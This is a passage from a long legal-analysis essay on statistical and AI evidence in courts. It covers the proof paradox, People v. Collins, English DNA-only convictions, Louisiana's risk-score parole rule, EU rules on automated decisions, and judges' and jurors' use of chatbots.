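Agudo and colleagues suggest instead that people make the decision and the AI gives a second opinion, warning them of possible mistakes, with someone else reviewing any disagreement. Noti and Chen propose software that gives advice only when it is likely to help. Both ideas would spare judges from looking at every score. But if the software intervenes only when a judge is lenient, it will push decisions toward harsher outcomes, so the parties would need to know what triggers it.

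### What to tell a jury

Jurors can't follow the judges' procedure. They give no reasons for their verdict, so nobody could review their notes or find out what changed their minds. Judges also normally want jurors to keep an open mind until they have heard all the evidence, and asking for a written view halfway through would work against that. The safeguards for jurors have to come before the verdict, by controlling what evidence they hear, when they hear it, how a witness words it and what the judge tells them about it.

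Instructions alone are a weak safeguard. In the experiment on the Wisconsin warnings, the participants had jury experience, but the warnings did not change their decisions. Explaining a likelihood ratio to mock jurors barely improved their use of it. In the simulated commitment case from Minnesota, most mock jurors voted to commit the man without any risk assessment, despite instructions on the standard of proof.

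An instruction should therefore give jurors something specific to do with the output, instead of telling them only to be careful. For the burglary case in which software matched a blurred still to the defendant's passport photograph, a judge could say something like this (the error rate is invented, and the wording needs testing):

> "A computer program compared the picture from the shop with the defendant's passport photograph and gave a high similarity score. That score is not the probability that he is the person in the picture or that he committed the burglary. The expert told you that when she tested the program on pictures as dark and blurred as this one, it wrongly linked different people in about one comparison in 200. Consider whether those test pictures were really like the one in this case. When you begin your discussions, talk about the other evidence first, including his sister's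 testimony that he was in another city. Then ask what the program's result adds. You may accept the result, give it some weight or reject it, but you should not accept or reject it just because it came from a computer. You may convict only if all the evidence together makes you sure that he is guilty."

The second paragraph gives jurors a way to tell a reliable match from an unreliable one. A general warning that face recognition makes mistakes might only lower their trust in every match, including reliable ones. If an eyewitness picked the man out of a line-up after the software had selected him, the judge should also tell jurors that the two identifications are not independent.

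The request to discuss the other evidence first draws on the research on order, but by then the jurors have already heard about the match. In the first experiment by Agudo and colleagues, the people who saw the AI's rating first gave their own judgments after it had left the screen, and only 36.8% were correct. Telling jurors to put the match aside for a while is unlikely to undo its influence.

Ideally, jurors would hear the sister and the other witnesses before the software's result. Lawyers usually choose the order of their own witnesses, and the prosecution presents its case first, so a judge can't always arrange this. But the judge can ask the prosecutor to call the software expert last, and can explain what a similarity score means both just before the expert testifies and at the end of the trial.

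## Deciding whether an output may settle a case alone

Telling jurors to discuss the other evidence first helps only if there is other evidence. Sometimes a DNA match is all the prosecution has, and in Louisiana a risk score alone can deny a prisoner parole. Even when an output is reliable and everyone understands it, a court has to ask whether it should be enough to decide the case by itself.

### The spectators who may not have paid

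The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen set out the problem in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). A thousand people are watching a rodeo. The organiser knows that only 499 of them paid, so the other 501 must have climbed over the fence. There are no tickets and no witnesses. The organiser picks one spectator and sues him for the price of admission. In a civil case the organiser only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, and the chance that this man didn't pay is 501 in 1,000, or 50.1%. It seems the organiser should win.

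Most people think that result is wrong. The organiser could use the same argument against everyone in the stands and collect 1,000 fees, 499 of them from people who had already paid. Yet a court would make fewer mistakes by finding everyone liable (499) than by finding nobody liable (501). Philosophers call this conflict the proof paradox.

The difficulty remains even when the percentage is higher. Suppose 999 of the 1,000 spectators climbed the fence, which is a crime. A spectator picked at random is then 99.9% likely to be guilty, which may well be higher than the probability of guilt in many trials that end in conviction. Most people would still refuse to convict him just because he was sitting there.

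### Four explanations

Laurence Tribe, a law professor at Harvard, argued in *Trial by Mathematics* (1971) that trials serve purposes besides accuracy, such as expressing respect for the accused, partly through the presumption of innocence. A jury that knowingly convicts on a 99.9% probability of guilt announces that it will accept one wrongful conviction in a thousand. Tribe thought that saying this openly would damage the trial even if the number of mistakes stayed the same. He also suspected that parties who rely on a bare statistic have neglected better evidence.

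That suspicion is a good reason to rule against the organiser, who could have sold tickets, but it doesn't help when nobody could have collected better evidence. The argument about respect has a different weakness. A jury that relies on an eyewitness also accepts a risk of convicting an innocent person, even though it can't put a figure on that risk.

Charles Nesson, also at Harvard, proposed in *The Evidence or the Event?* (1985) that a verdict must be a publicly acceptable statement about what happened. People who hear "He climbed the fence" learn that the law punishes fence-climbers, whereas "He very probably climbed the fence" sounds like a bet. This may explain why people dislike such verdicts, but public acceptance is a poor guide to whether a verdict is right. For years the public accepted the Horizon convictions as statements about theft, although in many branches there had been no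 theft.

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argues in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) that what is missing is a causal connection. A witness who saw the man on the fence says so because he was on it, while the figure of 999 has no such connection to him in particular. Her account fits the way lawyers talk about evidence "against the defendant". But causal connections can be unreliable. Someone who glimpsed the fence at dusk might be right only 60% of the time, and Thomson's account needs a further reason to prefer that testimony to a figure of 99.9%.

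David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher offered such a reason in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012). They call evidence sensitive if it would probably have been different had the facts been different. If the man had paid, the organiser would have counted 998 climbers instead of 999 and could have accused him anyway, but a careful witness would not have reported seeing him on the fence. Enoch and his colleagues think sensitivity matters because of incentives. If sitting in the stands is enough for a conviction, paying does not protect anyone, so the law gives spectators no reason to pay.

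This seems the best of the four explanations, partly because a court can apply it to a machine by asking whether the output would have been different if this person had not done what they are accused of. A breath-test device does well, since a driver who had drunk less would have had a lower reading. Face recognition does less well, because if the burglar on the shop's camera was a stranger who resembles the defendant, the software might have picked the defendant anyway. A darker or more blurred picture makes that more likely.

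### Whether all evidence is statistical

Frederick Schauer, a law professor at the University of Virginia, and others reject the idea that statistics are a separate and inferior kind of evidence. In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), Schauer argued that evidence supposedly about an individual also depends on generalisations. Jurors believe an eyewitness because people who see a face in good light often recognise it later, which is a generalisation about witnesses even if nobody has measured it. A court that rejects a 95% statistic and then relies on a type of witness who is right 70% of the time will make more mistakes, some of which will harm innocent people.

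Schauer's argument refutes the complaint that an output is "only a statistic", but not the argument from sensitivity. Jurors may trust a witness because of a generalisation, but what the witness reports still depends on what the defendant did. A lawyer can also ask the witness about the fence that evening, whereas questions about the crowd reveal nothing more about any one man in it.

### The couple in the yellow car

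The best-known attempt to prove identity by arithmetic is in *People v. Collins* (1968), a Supreme Court of California case. In June 1964 someone pushed Juanita Brooks to the ground in a Los Angeles alley and took her purse. Brooks saw a young woman with blond hair running away. A neighbour saw a white woman with a blond ponytail get into a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and moustache. Police arrested Janet and Malcolm Collins, who roughly fitted the description. At trial Brooks could not identify Janet and had never seen Malcolm. The neighbour identified Malcolm, but had been unsure at an earlier line-up.

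To strengthen the case, the prosecutor called a mathematics instructor to explain the product rule. This rule says that the probability of several independent things occurring together is the product of their separate probabilities. The prosecutor then supplied the probabilities himself:

| Feature | Assumed frequency |
|---|---|
| Partly yellow car | 1 in 10 |
| Man with a moustache | 1 in 4 |
| Woman with a ponytail | 1 in 10 |
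| Woman with blond hair | 1 in 3 |
| Black man with a beard | 1 in 10 |
| Interracial couple in a car | 1 in 1,000 |

Multiplying them gives 1 in 12 million. The prosecutor called his figures conservative and suggested that the true chance of anyone else matching was closer to one in a billion. The jury convicted both defendants.

Malcolm appealed, and the court overturned his conviction. Nobody had offered any evidence for the six figures. The features were also not independent, because many men with beards have moustaches. If nine in ten bearded men have one, the factor for the moustache should be 0.9 instead of 0.25, and that correction alone changes 1 in 12 million to about 1 in 3.3 million.

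The court also explained why accurate figures would not have been enough. The prosecutor's number measured how rare such couples were, but the jury had to decide which matching couple, if there were several, had robbed Brooks. Accepting his figures, the court calculated a chance of over 40% that at least one other couple matched. If 12 million couples might have been in the area, the expected number of matches is one. The chance is then 37% that no couple matches, 37% that exactly one does and 26% that two or more do. The witnesses saw a matching couple, so there was at least one, and the chance of two or more becomes 26/63, or about 41%.

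That answer depends heavily on the number of couples. With 2 million instead of 12 million, it falls to about 8%. Even 8% is far higher than the one in 12 million chance of innocence that the prosecution invited the jury to infer. The court compared convicting on such evidence to convicting a man because a witness saw either him or his twin.

The judges did not want to ban mathematics from trials, though they called it "a veritable sorcerer in our computerized society". *Collins* is not a pure example of the proof paradox, because its figures had no basis. But the judges' point about other matching couples also applies to sound figures, including the frequency of a DNA profile that several people in a city share.

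### A DNA match against all the other evidence

The prosecution had a much better number in the rape case against Denis Adams than in the Collinses' case, but all the evidence except the DNA match favoured the defence. Balding (1997) reports in *Probable cause?* that the prosecution put the likelihood ratio for the match at 200 million, while the defence suggested it might be as low as 2 million. The defence started from roughly the number of men in the area, allowed for the evidence in Adams's favour, and argued that the final odds of guilt could reasonably be as low as 3 to 1.

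Invented figures show how a ratio in the millions can lead to such modest odds. Suppose the odds start at 1 to 100,000. A likelihood ratio of 2 million raises them to 20 to 1. If Adams's alibi and the victim's failure to identify him together have a ratio of 0.15, the odds fall to 3 to 1, which is a probability of 75%. With the prosecution's ratio of 200 million, the final odds would be 300 to 1, or 99.7%. The same jury could therefore reasonably convict or acquit depending on which scientist it believed. Neither figure allows for a laboratory mistake.

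Adams's first conviction failed on appeal in 1996 because the judge had not summed up the statistical evidence properly. The appeal judges expressed scepticism about formulas in *Regina v Adams*, but the judge at the retrial let the defence explain Bayes' theorem again. Balding reports that the jurors received calculators and a form for entering their own probabilities. They also convicted Adams, and the Court of Appeal dismissed his second appeal and repeated its objection to the method.

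The court objected to the formula but left the jury free to let a DNA match outweigh everything else. That is risky because jurors, who are not allowed to multiply the numbers, still have to compare "one in 200 million" with unquantified testimony from a witness who said the defendant was the wrong man.

### When English courts accept DNA alone

English judges were once wary of cases that rested on DNA alone. The case digest *Lashley, Regina v* describes a 2000 appeal in which the court held that the trial judge should have stopped the case. The prosecution needed some independent evidence connecting the defendant with the crime, though very little might be enough. As late as 2015, in *Bryon*, the court suggested that a defendant's DNA in a mixture on a movable object at the scene could not support a conviction by itself.

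The Court of Appeal rejected that rule in *R v Tsekiri* (2017). A man had opened Janice Carr's car door, grabbed her and taken her necklace. A swab from the door handle contained DNA from at least two people. The main profile matched Jonathan Tsekiri, with a match probability of one in a billion. Carr did not pick him out at an identification procedure, and he answered no questions. The court accepted that the DNA was the only evidence against him at the end of the prosecution's case, and it upheld the conviction.

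It said that whether DNA alone is enough depends on questions such as these:

- Is there evidence of an innocent explanation for the DNA?
- Did the offender use or leave the object during the crime?
- How easily could someone have moved the object?
- Does anything link the defendant to the area?
- If the sample is a mixture, is the defendant the main contributor?
- Did the DNA more likely come from direct contact or from someone or something else?

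Most of these questions concern how the DNA got there, which the rarity of the profile can't show. They fit the explanations of Thomson and of Enoch and his colleagues well. The robber certainly touched the handle, and if Tsekiri had been somewhere else all week, his DNA would probably not have been the main profile on it. The court contrasted this with a cigarette end found in the street after a robbery, which an innocent man could have dropped earlier. In *FNC*, an earlier case at the other extreme, a man had left semen on a woman's clothing during an assault. Whoever left it was guilty, so the match only had to identify him.

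An innocent person can also often explain a DNA match, for instance by saying he parked cars for a living. The rodeo spectator can only say that he paid, as every other spectator would. But a man whose DNA reached a stranger's car on someone else's hand may have no idea how it got there. The court said that a lack of explanation does not usually add to the prosecution's case at this stage. In practice, though, an unexplained match puts pressure on the defendant to find an explanation.

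*Tsekiri* decided that the jury could hear such a case through to a verdict. The jurors still had to be sure that he was the robber, and they could have acquitted him. The ruling is therefore about whether the evidence was sufficient, and it doesn't establish a rule that a one-in-a-billion match proves guilt. Such a rule would also fail for identical twins, because standard DNA tests can't tell them apart and the comparison in *Collins* is literally true of them.

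A later appeal shows how much can depend on ordinary evidence that nobody collected. In *R v Michael Ward* (2025), police had chased four men standing around a stolen car, and one escaped. Someone had hidden a pair of jeans in a lavatory at a nearby hotel, and glass on the jeans matched a broken window at a burgled house. DNA on the inner waistband came from at least six people. The main profile matched Ward, with a likelihood ratio above one billion. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction, relying on the DNA together with the glass, the hiding place and the distance from the stolen car.

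About an hour into deliberations, a juror asked what size the jeans were. Ward's mother had testified that he weighed 27 stone (about 380 pounds) around the time of the burglaries. Neither side had given evidence of the jeans' size, so the judge told the jurors that the law did not allow him to answer. Knowing the size would have been a better test of whether Ward wore the jeans than a larger likelihood ratio. Tribe's suspicion of parties who offer only a statistic applies here, because someone could have found the size by reading the label.

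### Why predictions are different

A prisoner's future conduct, unlike a past crime, cannot have left traces such as DNA. Anyone predicting it must reason from what similar people have done, whether a program counts the cases or a parole board member remembers them.

This weakens one common objection to risk scores. Experts told ProPublica in 2025 that a tool may correctly predict that 40 of 100 people will reoffend without identifying which 40, and Wisconsin's highest court required a similar warning in *Loomis*. But a parole board can't identify the 40 either. If these decisions could never rest on group frequencies, nobody could make them, including the decision to release someone as a good risk.

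A group frequency may be the only basis for a prediction, but someone still has to choose the group. A man with three old drug convictions belongs to the group of people with that record, and he may also belong to the smaller group who have since finished treatment and stayed out of trouble for years. A tool that uses only old facts puts him in the larger group whatever he does. For predictions, the counterpart of the sensitivity test is therefore whether the estimate would change if the person had changed.

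A criminal trial has a fixed standard of proof, but a prediction leaves open how much risk is acceptable. Making a score binding fixes the acceptable level of risk in advance for everyone.

### Louisiana's parole rule

Louisiana made such a choice in 2024. According to the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 11 (SB 5)* (2024), the parole board can release a prisoner only if a validated risk assessment has rated the prisoner "low risk". The prisoner must also go three years without a major disciplinary offence, complete certain programmes and win the vote of every board member at the hearing. The rule took effect on August 1, 2024. The Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 6 (HB 9)* (2024) describes a companion law that ended parole for most people whose offences date from that day or later, so the score matters mainly to people who committed their crimes earlier.

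The state uses a tool called TIGER, short for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry. ProPublica reports that the corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University (LSU) developed it with a $1.75 million federal grant. They meant it to show which prisoners most needed counselling, treatment or job training. The tool considers factors such as a prisoner's crimes, work history, age at first arrest and past parole violations, but not anything the prisoner has done in prison to reform.

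Calvin Alexander was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair when officials wrote, two months before his parole hearing, that he was no longer eligible because TIGER had rated him a moderate risk. He had served more than half of a 20-year sentence for drug offences, taken anger management classes and learned a trade. Alonzo Allen, who had a similar record and the same score, had appeared before the parole board in 2021. A board member asked him whether the instrument might be wrong, his warden praised his work, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later he was driving a truck and had not violated his parole.

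Allen's success shows what the old procedure could take into account, but not that his score was wrong, because most people with a moderate score might succeed. About 13,000 prisoners, nearly half the total, had moderate or high scores, though some were ineligible for parole anyway.

The law also leaves much to officials. It does not say what probability of reoffending counts as "low", and it requires a rating from an instrument approved by the head of the corrections department. A change of instrument or cut-off could therefore make thousands of people eligible or ineligible without a vote in the legislature. The same kind of scoring can serve opposite policies. LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021) credits the university's risk research with helping to cut the state's prison population by almost a quarter in three years.

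Parole has since become rare. Verite News' *Louisiana paroles its lowest number of prisoners in 20 years* (2026) compares Governor Jeff Landry's first two years in office with the two years before:

| | Two years before Landry | Landry's first two years |
|---|---|---|
| Parole hearings | 1,785 | 714 |
| Prisoners paroled | 858 | 185 |
| Share of hearings ending in parole | 48% | 26% |

If the board had kept granting parole in 48% of hearings, the 714 hearings would have produced about 343 releases. Fewer hearings therefore account for roughly 515 of the 673 missing releases, and a stricter board accounts for the other 158. The score caused only part of the fall in hearings. The requirement of a clean record also kept people from getting hearings, and both rules applied only from August 2024. The board's director told ProPublica that an earlier reform had already released many of the people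 who qualified. The board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of the score between August 1 and mid-December 2024, which is the clearest figure for its effect.

The legislature has not removed the rule since. The Louisiana Legislature's *Act No. 158* (2025) extended the three-year disciplinary requirement to other forms of parole. It also created a separate route for prisoners whom the federal government wants to deport, if the governor and the local district attorney approve. That route's listed conditions do not include a low risk score, so officials can still use their own judgment in those cases. Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara (2026), in *Louisiana’s Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More*, still described the algorithm's control over parole in May 2026.

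A court might still strike down the rule. The U.S. Constitution forbids laws that increase the punishment for a crime after it was committed, and Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told ProPublica that this rule appears to do that.

### When Europe treats a score as the decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation might try to avoid this restriction by having one company calculate a score and an employee of another company sign the refusal.

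In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered whether producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sends lenders a probability that someone will repay, and it argued that the lender made the decision. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a site about constitutional law, the court relied on the German judges' description of how lenders acted in practice, where a poor score almost always led to a refusal. It held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as quoted by the law firm Michalsons.

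Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the CJEU read Article 22 as a general prohibition, so it applies even if the person does not object. The article allows exceptions, including for decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. The CJEU sent the case back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law provided such an exception.

A separate EU directive, rather than the GDPR, governs criminal courts and prisons when they prosecute or punish people, and it has its own restriction on automated decisions. The reasoning in SCHUFA is still useful to any court, because it depends on how a score affects the decision rather than on who signs the order. By that test, TIGER decides the case of every prisoner it rates above low risk, but a bail score that judges often disregard does not decide the case. Cases between these two are harder to classify,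 since the ruling gives no percentage at which reliance becomes "strong", and a court would need records of how often people depart from the score.

The EU's AI Act adds rules about the people who use such systems. Gültekin-Várkonyi explains that the Act treats AI as high-risk when judges use it to help establish facts, interpret the law or apply it to a case. An explanatory recital says the final decision must remain a human activity, but recitals are not binding. Article 14 is binding and, besides the duty about awareness of automation bias, requires companies that build high-risk systems to design them so that human overseers can disregard or reverse the output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills.

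Laux and Ruschemeier criticise this division because only the builder has a duty concerning automation bias, although the workplace also affects how much people rely on a machine. A company could include a clear notice about automation bias, and a court could still give the judge forty files to finish in one morning. The Act also does not require anyone to show that the judge's view was independent.

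Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties for high-risk systems would apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as courts. A lawyer who wants to rely on Article 14 should therefore check the amended timetable first.

The American and European rules compare as follows:

| Rule | What it does with the score | Main weakness |
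|---|---|---|
| Louisiana's parole law | Refuses parole to anyone without a low-risk rating | Nobody can correct the result for a person the tool misjudges |
| *Loomis* in Wisconsin | Lets a judge consider a score but not base a prison term on it | Outsiders can't tell how much it counted |
| GDPR Article 22 after SCHUFA | Treats the score as the decision if others draw strongly on it, and generally prohibits that | "Strongly" has no clear limit, and there are exceptions |
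| AI Act Article 14 | Makes builders enable people to understand and override the output | People may still follow it without thinking |

### The case for binding rules

The best argument for binding a decision to a score is that people are inconsistent. ProPublica reports that members of Louisiana's parole board receive cases at random, so over time they should see similar prisoners. Yet two members voted for parole in about 21% of their cases, while the chair did so at nearly twice that rate. A prisoner's freedom can therefore depend on who is on the panel. A rule based on a score treats people with the same recorded facts alike, and it prevents a panel member's dislike of someone's accent or skin colour at the hearing from affecting the decision.

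A binding rule is also public. A legislature has to vote for it, and researchers can measure its effects on different groups more easily than the effects of seven board members' private reasons. If people usually make predictions worse when they override a score, allowing overrides also reduces accuracy. Patrick McMath, the senator who sponsored Louisiana's law, made the more practical argument that removing hopeless applications would let the board concentrate on deserving ones. But the board's caseload had already fallen by 40% between 2016 and 2023.

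These are serious arguments, but Louisiana's law is a poor way to act on them. The board must refuse a prisoner with a moderate score, while a prisoner with a low score only gets a hearing before the same inconsistent members, any one of whom can now block release. In August 2025 four of five members voted to free Ray Soileau, whose mother and the local assistant police chief both supported him. The fifth voted no, and he must wait five years to apply again. Soileau would have needed a unanimous vote under the old law as well, but the new one extends that requirement to everyone. A state that wanted consistency would also limit the board's discretion over low-risk prisoners, perhaps by releasing them unless the board could give a specific reason against it.

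Applying a rule consistently also repeats any mistake in it. A badly chosen cut-off affects every prisoner near it, while a prejudiced board member affects the cases that member hears, and colleagues may disagree. Prejudice can also enter through the data. Megan Stevenson, an economist at the University of Virginia School of Law, told ProPublica that using work history makes poor people less eligible for parole than rich people. She added that Black people use illegal drugs at about the same rate as white people but are arrested and convicted more often, so counting drug convictions carries that difference into the score.

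The incentive argument about the rodeo applies here too. Officials told Alexander that nothing he did could lower his score. The law still requires good behaviour and completed courses, but these no longer help someone with a moderate rating. He said that other prisoners had lost hope and turned to drugs and violence. That is one man's account, but one would expect this result when good conduct makes no difference.

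Treating the score as a presumption could keep much of the consistency. The score would set the normal outcome, whether for or against release, and the board could depart from it only if it named a fact the tool had not counted, such as Alexander's blindness. Another panel would review the departures, and the state would publish how often each member made them and what happened to the people released. If the departures proved arbitrary, the legislature would have evidence for narrowing them.

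## When judges and jurors consult AI models themselves

A DNA match or risk score usually reaches a court through a prosecutor, an expert or a state agency, so the other side at least knows it exists. A judge or juror who types a question into ChatGPT gets an output that nobody has offered in evidence. The lawyers don't know about it, so they can't cross-examine anyone on it or call an expert to dispute it.

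The answer can also depend on how someone asks the question. In the burglary case with the blurred still, one juror might ask a chatbot how accurate face recognition is and read that the best systems rarely make mistakes. Another might ask whether it has led to wrongful arrests and read about several. Both answers could be true, but neither would be about the camera or software used in this case. If a juror described the case instead, the answer would depend on whether they mentioned the sister's testimony.

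### What judges use AI models for

Judges can use AI for clerical help, legal research, summaries of evidence and proposed outcomes. A mistake in a speech that a chatbot helped to write harms nobody's case. Errors in legal research can do harm, but the parties can look up the cases a judge cites. Summaries of evidence are riskier, because a judge who reads only the summary of a long file can't tell whether it left out an alibi witness. A proposed outcome can anchor a judge just as a risk score can, and there is usually no validation study to support it. A judge who asks for a proposed outcome should at least record a provisional view first.

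Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, surveyed a random sample of 502 American federal judges in December 2025 and received 112 replies. More than 60% of those who replied had used an AI tool in their work, but only 22% did so daily or weekly. They used tools built into legal databases more than general chatbots. The table shows some of the uses that 110 of them reported:

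| Use | Share of judges |
|---|---|
| Drafting letters, emails or articles | 7.3% |
| Legal research | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
| Drafting orders, opinions or other case documents | 1.8% |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Making decisions | 1.8% |

The last row represents two judges, and "making decisions" could mean anything from ruling on a motion to choosing a hearing date. The figures may also be too low. Judges who rely heavily on AI may not have wanted to reply, and fifteen judges who said they did not use AI in their work had earlier reported using an AI tool. One judge denied using AI but received research from a spouse who used it. Several did not know what their staff did.

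A larger survey, which the federal rules committee discussed in May 2026, was about deepfakes, so it does not fill this gap. Of the 931 judges who replied, only 15 said that a party in one of their cases had challenged a recording or picture as a deepfake, according to U.S. Courts' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026).

For the National Center for State Courts' *Judicial use of generative AI*, researchers in late 2025 interviewed 13 state and federal judges who had adopted AI early. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reports that the judges found it most useful for administrative work, though some also used it to summarise long filings or draft text. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) describes how Anthony Porcelli, a magistrate judge in Florida, used an AI tool during a hearing to research a question that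 had just come up. A judge who does this can read the answer aloud and let the lawyers respond at once.

### Official guidance and mistakes in court orders

In July 2025, the American federal judiciary issued interim guidance that allows judges and their staff to use AI but cautions them against delegating core judicial functions to it, such as deciding cases. Under the guidance, they should check what AI produces and consider whether to disclose its use. The guidance leaves much for individual courts to decide, and in a letter to Senator Charles Grassley, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts raised the idea of a website where courts could share their policies.

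In the survey by Jaitley and colleagues, a third of the judges allowed their staff to use AI, 20% formally prohibited it, 18% discouraged it and 24% had no official policy. About 61% said that court administrators had not offered them training or that they weren't sure whether they had.

The judiciary of England and Wales published its first guidance on AI in December 2023 and revised it in 2025. The guidance accepts AI for tasks such as summarising text and writing emails, but recommends against using it for legal analysis or for research that a judge can't verify independently. Judges remain personally responsible for whatever appears in their name. In June 2026 the Deputy Prime Minister, David Lammy, announced AI tools for judges and AI legal assistants for the Crown Courts, aimed at reducing record backlogs, according to Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown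 Courts at London Tech Week* (2026). A judge with a backlog has good reason to want an AI summary but little time to check it against the file.

National Law Review's *A New Threat to a Fair Trial* (2026) mentions decisions by two federal judges that contained serious factual errors linked to AI. Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi withdrew the decisions in July 2025 after lawyers pointed out the errors. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley later released, Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission, and Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, while drafting. Both drafts went out before the usual checks.

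A judge can also adopt a machine's mistake without using AI. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), Georgia's Court of Appeals set aside an order in a divorce case because the order relied on two cases that did not exist. A lawyer had apparently drafted the order, and the trial judge had signed it.

People caught these errors because the orders were public and lawyers could check them. Invented cases should become rarer as models improve and legal tools draw on real databases. A clerk for one judge in the survey asked a chatbot for a legal memo as an experiment and found that 10 of the 11 cases it cited were fake. A clerk today would probably get a better result. A summary that misses the point of a witness's testimony is a more lasting problem. It may contain no false statement, and if only the judge sees it, nobody else can object.

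### Why jurors may not ask a chatbot

Jurors must decide a case on the evidence they hear in court and the law as the judge explains it. This lets both sides answer anything that might count against them. The ban on outside research therefore covers true information as well as false. Eckler (2026) describes a Tennessee medical case in which a juror went home during deliberations and read the warning label on an EpiPen, which injects epinephrine. The treating doctors' decision not to give epinephrine was a central issue in the trial, and the dispute over the juror's conduct went to the state's Supreme Court.

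Jurors may not ask a chatbot about their case because its answer comes from outside the courtroom, just as a neighbour's would. In England and Wales, jurors who research their case during the trial commit a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. The statute defines research to include asking a question and searching an electronic database, so it easily covers using a chatbot. In the United States, NAAG, the association of state attorneys general, cites the Supreme Court's rule in *Remmer v. United States* that private communication with a juror about a pending case is presumptively prejudicial. That rule grew out of contact between people, and courts may have to decide how well it fits a conversation with software.

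National Law Review considers chatbots more dangerous than ordinary web searches. A juror who asks what "negligence" means may get a confident answer, with citations, that describes the law of another state. A chatbot can also take a juror's account of the trial and recommend a verdict, which a search usually can't do. If the account is one-sided, the recommendation may simply repeat the juror's own view with better arguments.

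In June 2026 a judge in Dallas, Georgia, stopped jury selection in the murder trial of Lacy Boles because a prospective juror had asked ChatGPT about the case and shared the answer with others who were waiting. Court TV's *Murder trial postponed after juror asks ChatGPT about the case* (2026) reports that the judge held this person in contempt, released the whole group and rescheduled the trial for November. The same month, a Los Angeles judge declared a mistrial in a civil case against the singer Chris Brown because a juror had done ordinary online research and shared it with other jurors, according to Curcio (2026), in *Judge Declares Mistrial in Chris Brown Dog-Mauling Trial After Juror Misconduct*. Courts so far seem to treat AI queries and ordinary online research much alike. Both incidents were so disruptive because the information spread to other people.

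Other uses are harder to classify. During a long opioid trial in Florida, a juror apparently used Google's Gemini to write a note to the judge. The ABA Journal's *Judge declares mistrial in opioid case with deadlocked, squabbling jury* reports that the trial ended because the jurors could not agree. Even a request for help with wording, which may seem harmless, requires the juror to describe the deliberations, and the rewritten note may make the dispute sound different.

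As of late June 2026, there was no report of a court overturning a civil verdict because a juror had used AI, according to National Law Review, which suspects that such misconduct has gone undetected. If a court does learn of it, it has to find out which chatbot the juror used, what the juror asked and what the chatbot answered. A saved conversation could be a better record than anyone's memory of a talk with a neighbour. But U.S. federal rules generally stop jurors from testifying about how outside information affected their deliberations, so a judge has to estimate its likely effect.

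National Law Review recommends that judges name generative AI in jury instructions instead of mentioning only "internet research". This makes sense because jurors may not think of using a chatbot as research, and search engines now show unrequested AI answers. A judge could say, "Do not ask ChatGPT, Gemini or any other AI tool about this case, the people in it, the evidence or the law. If you have a question, write it down and give it to me." Inviting questions matters because a confused juror with nobody to ask will be more tempted to use a phone.

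### When a judge and an AI disagree

In *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025) tested whether jurors would follow an AI's advice over a judge's if courts openly gave it to them. They ran two online experiments, with methods registered in advance, in Japan, where ordinary citizens sit with professional judges and help choose sentences. In the first, 1,735 people read about a woman who had strangled her husband, and in the second, 1,731 people read about a man who had killed his mother.

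Half the participants in each experiment read a version with mitigating circumstances. The husband had been violent for years, or the mother had terminal cancer and wanted to die. Participants also learned that an experienced judge and an AI trained on past cases had received the same information and disagreed. For some, the judge recommended prison and the AI a suspended sentence, and for others the reverse. Participants then chose a number from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison).

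Xie (2026), in *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*, later reanalysed the data. The table combines the original averages with Xie's estimates of how much it mattered who recommended prison:

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People left after attention checks | 787 | 860 |
| Average sentence with mitigating circumstances | 3.43 | 3.64 |
| Average sentence without them | 5.20 | 5.98 |
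| Change when the judge, not the AI, recommended prison | +0.04 | −0.24 |
| 95% confidence interval for that change | −0.28 to +0.35 | −0.51 to +0.04 |

The facts of the case made a large difference, but the source of the advice had no statistically significant effect in either experiment (p = 0.75 and p = 0.10 in the original analysis). Watamura and colleagues had expected people to prefer the judge's advice when there were mitigating circumstances, but found no sign of this.

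A non-significant result means that the data would not be very surprising if there were no difference. This can also happen when a real difference exists but the study measures it imprecisely, so the result does not show that two things are equal. The data from the second experiment are compatible with no difference, but also with a shift of half a point towards the AI's recommendation.

To test for equality, a researcher chooses a difference too small to matter, then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. Xie chose a fifth of a standard deviation, about half a point on this scale. The first experiment passed. The second narrowly failed, with a p-value of 0.051 when passing required less than 0.05, so its result is inconclusive. Neither would have passed with a limit half as large.

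Even a result of exactly zero would not show that people trusted the judge and the AI equally. Participants may have ignored both, which the experiments could not detect because they had no group without advice. Or half may have followed the judge and half the AI, and the two effects would cancel out in the average. Watamura and colleagues therefore go too far when they suggest that people deferred to both equally. A better experiment would add one group with no advice, one with advice only from the judge and one with advice only from the AI.

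The attention checks also removed about half the participants in each experiment, although the source of the advice had no significant effect even with those participants included. The "AI" was only a label on a recommendation given without reasons. A real chatbot would argue for its recommendation and answer follow-up questions, which might make it much more persuasive.

### Three AI models as a jury

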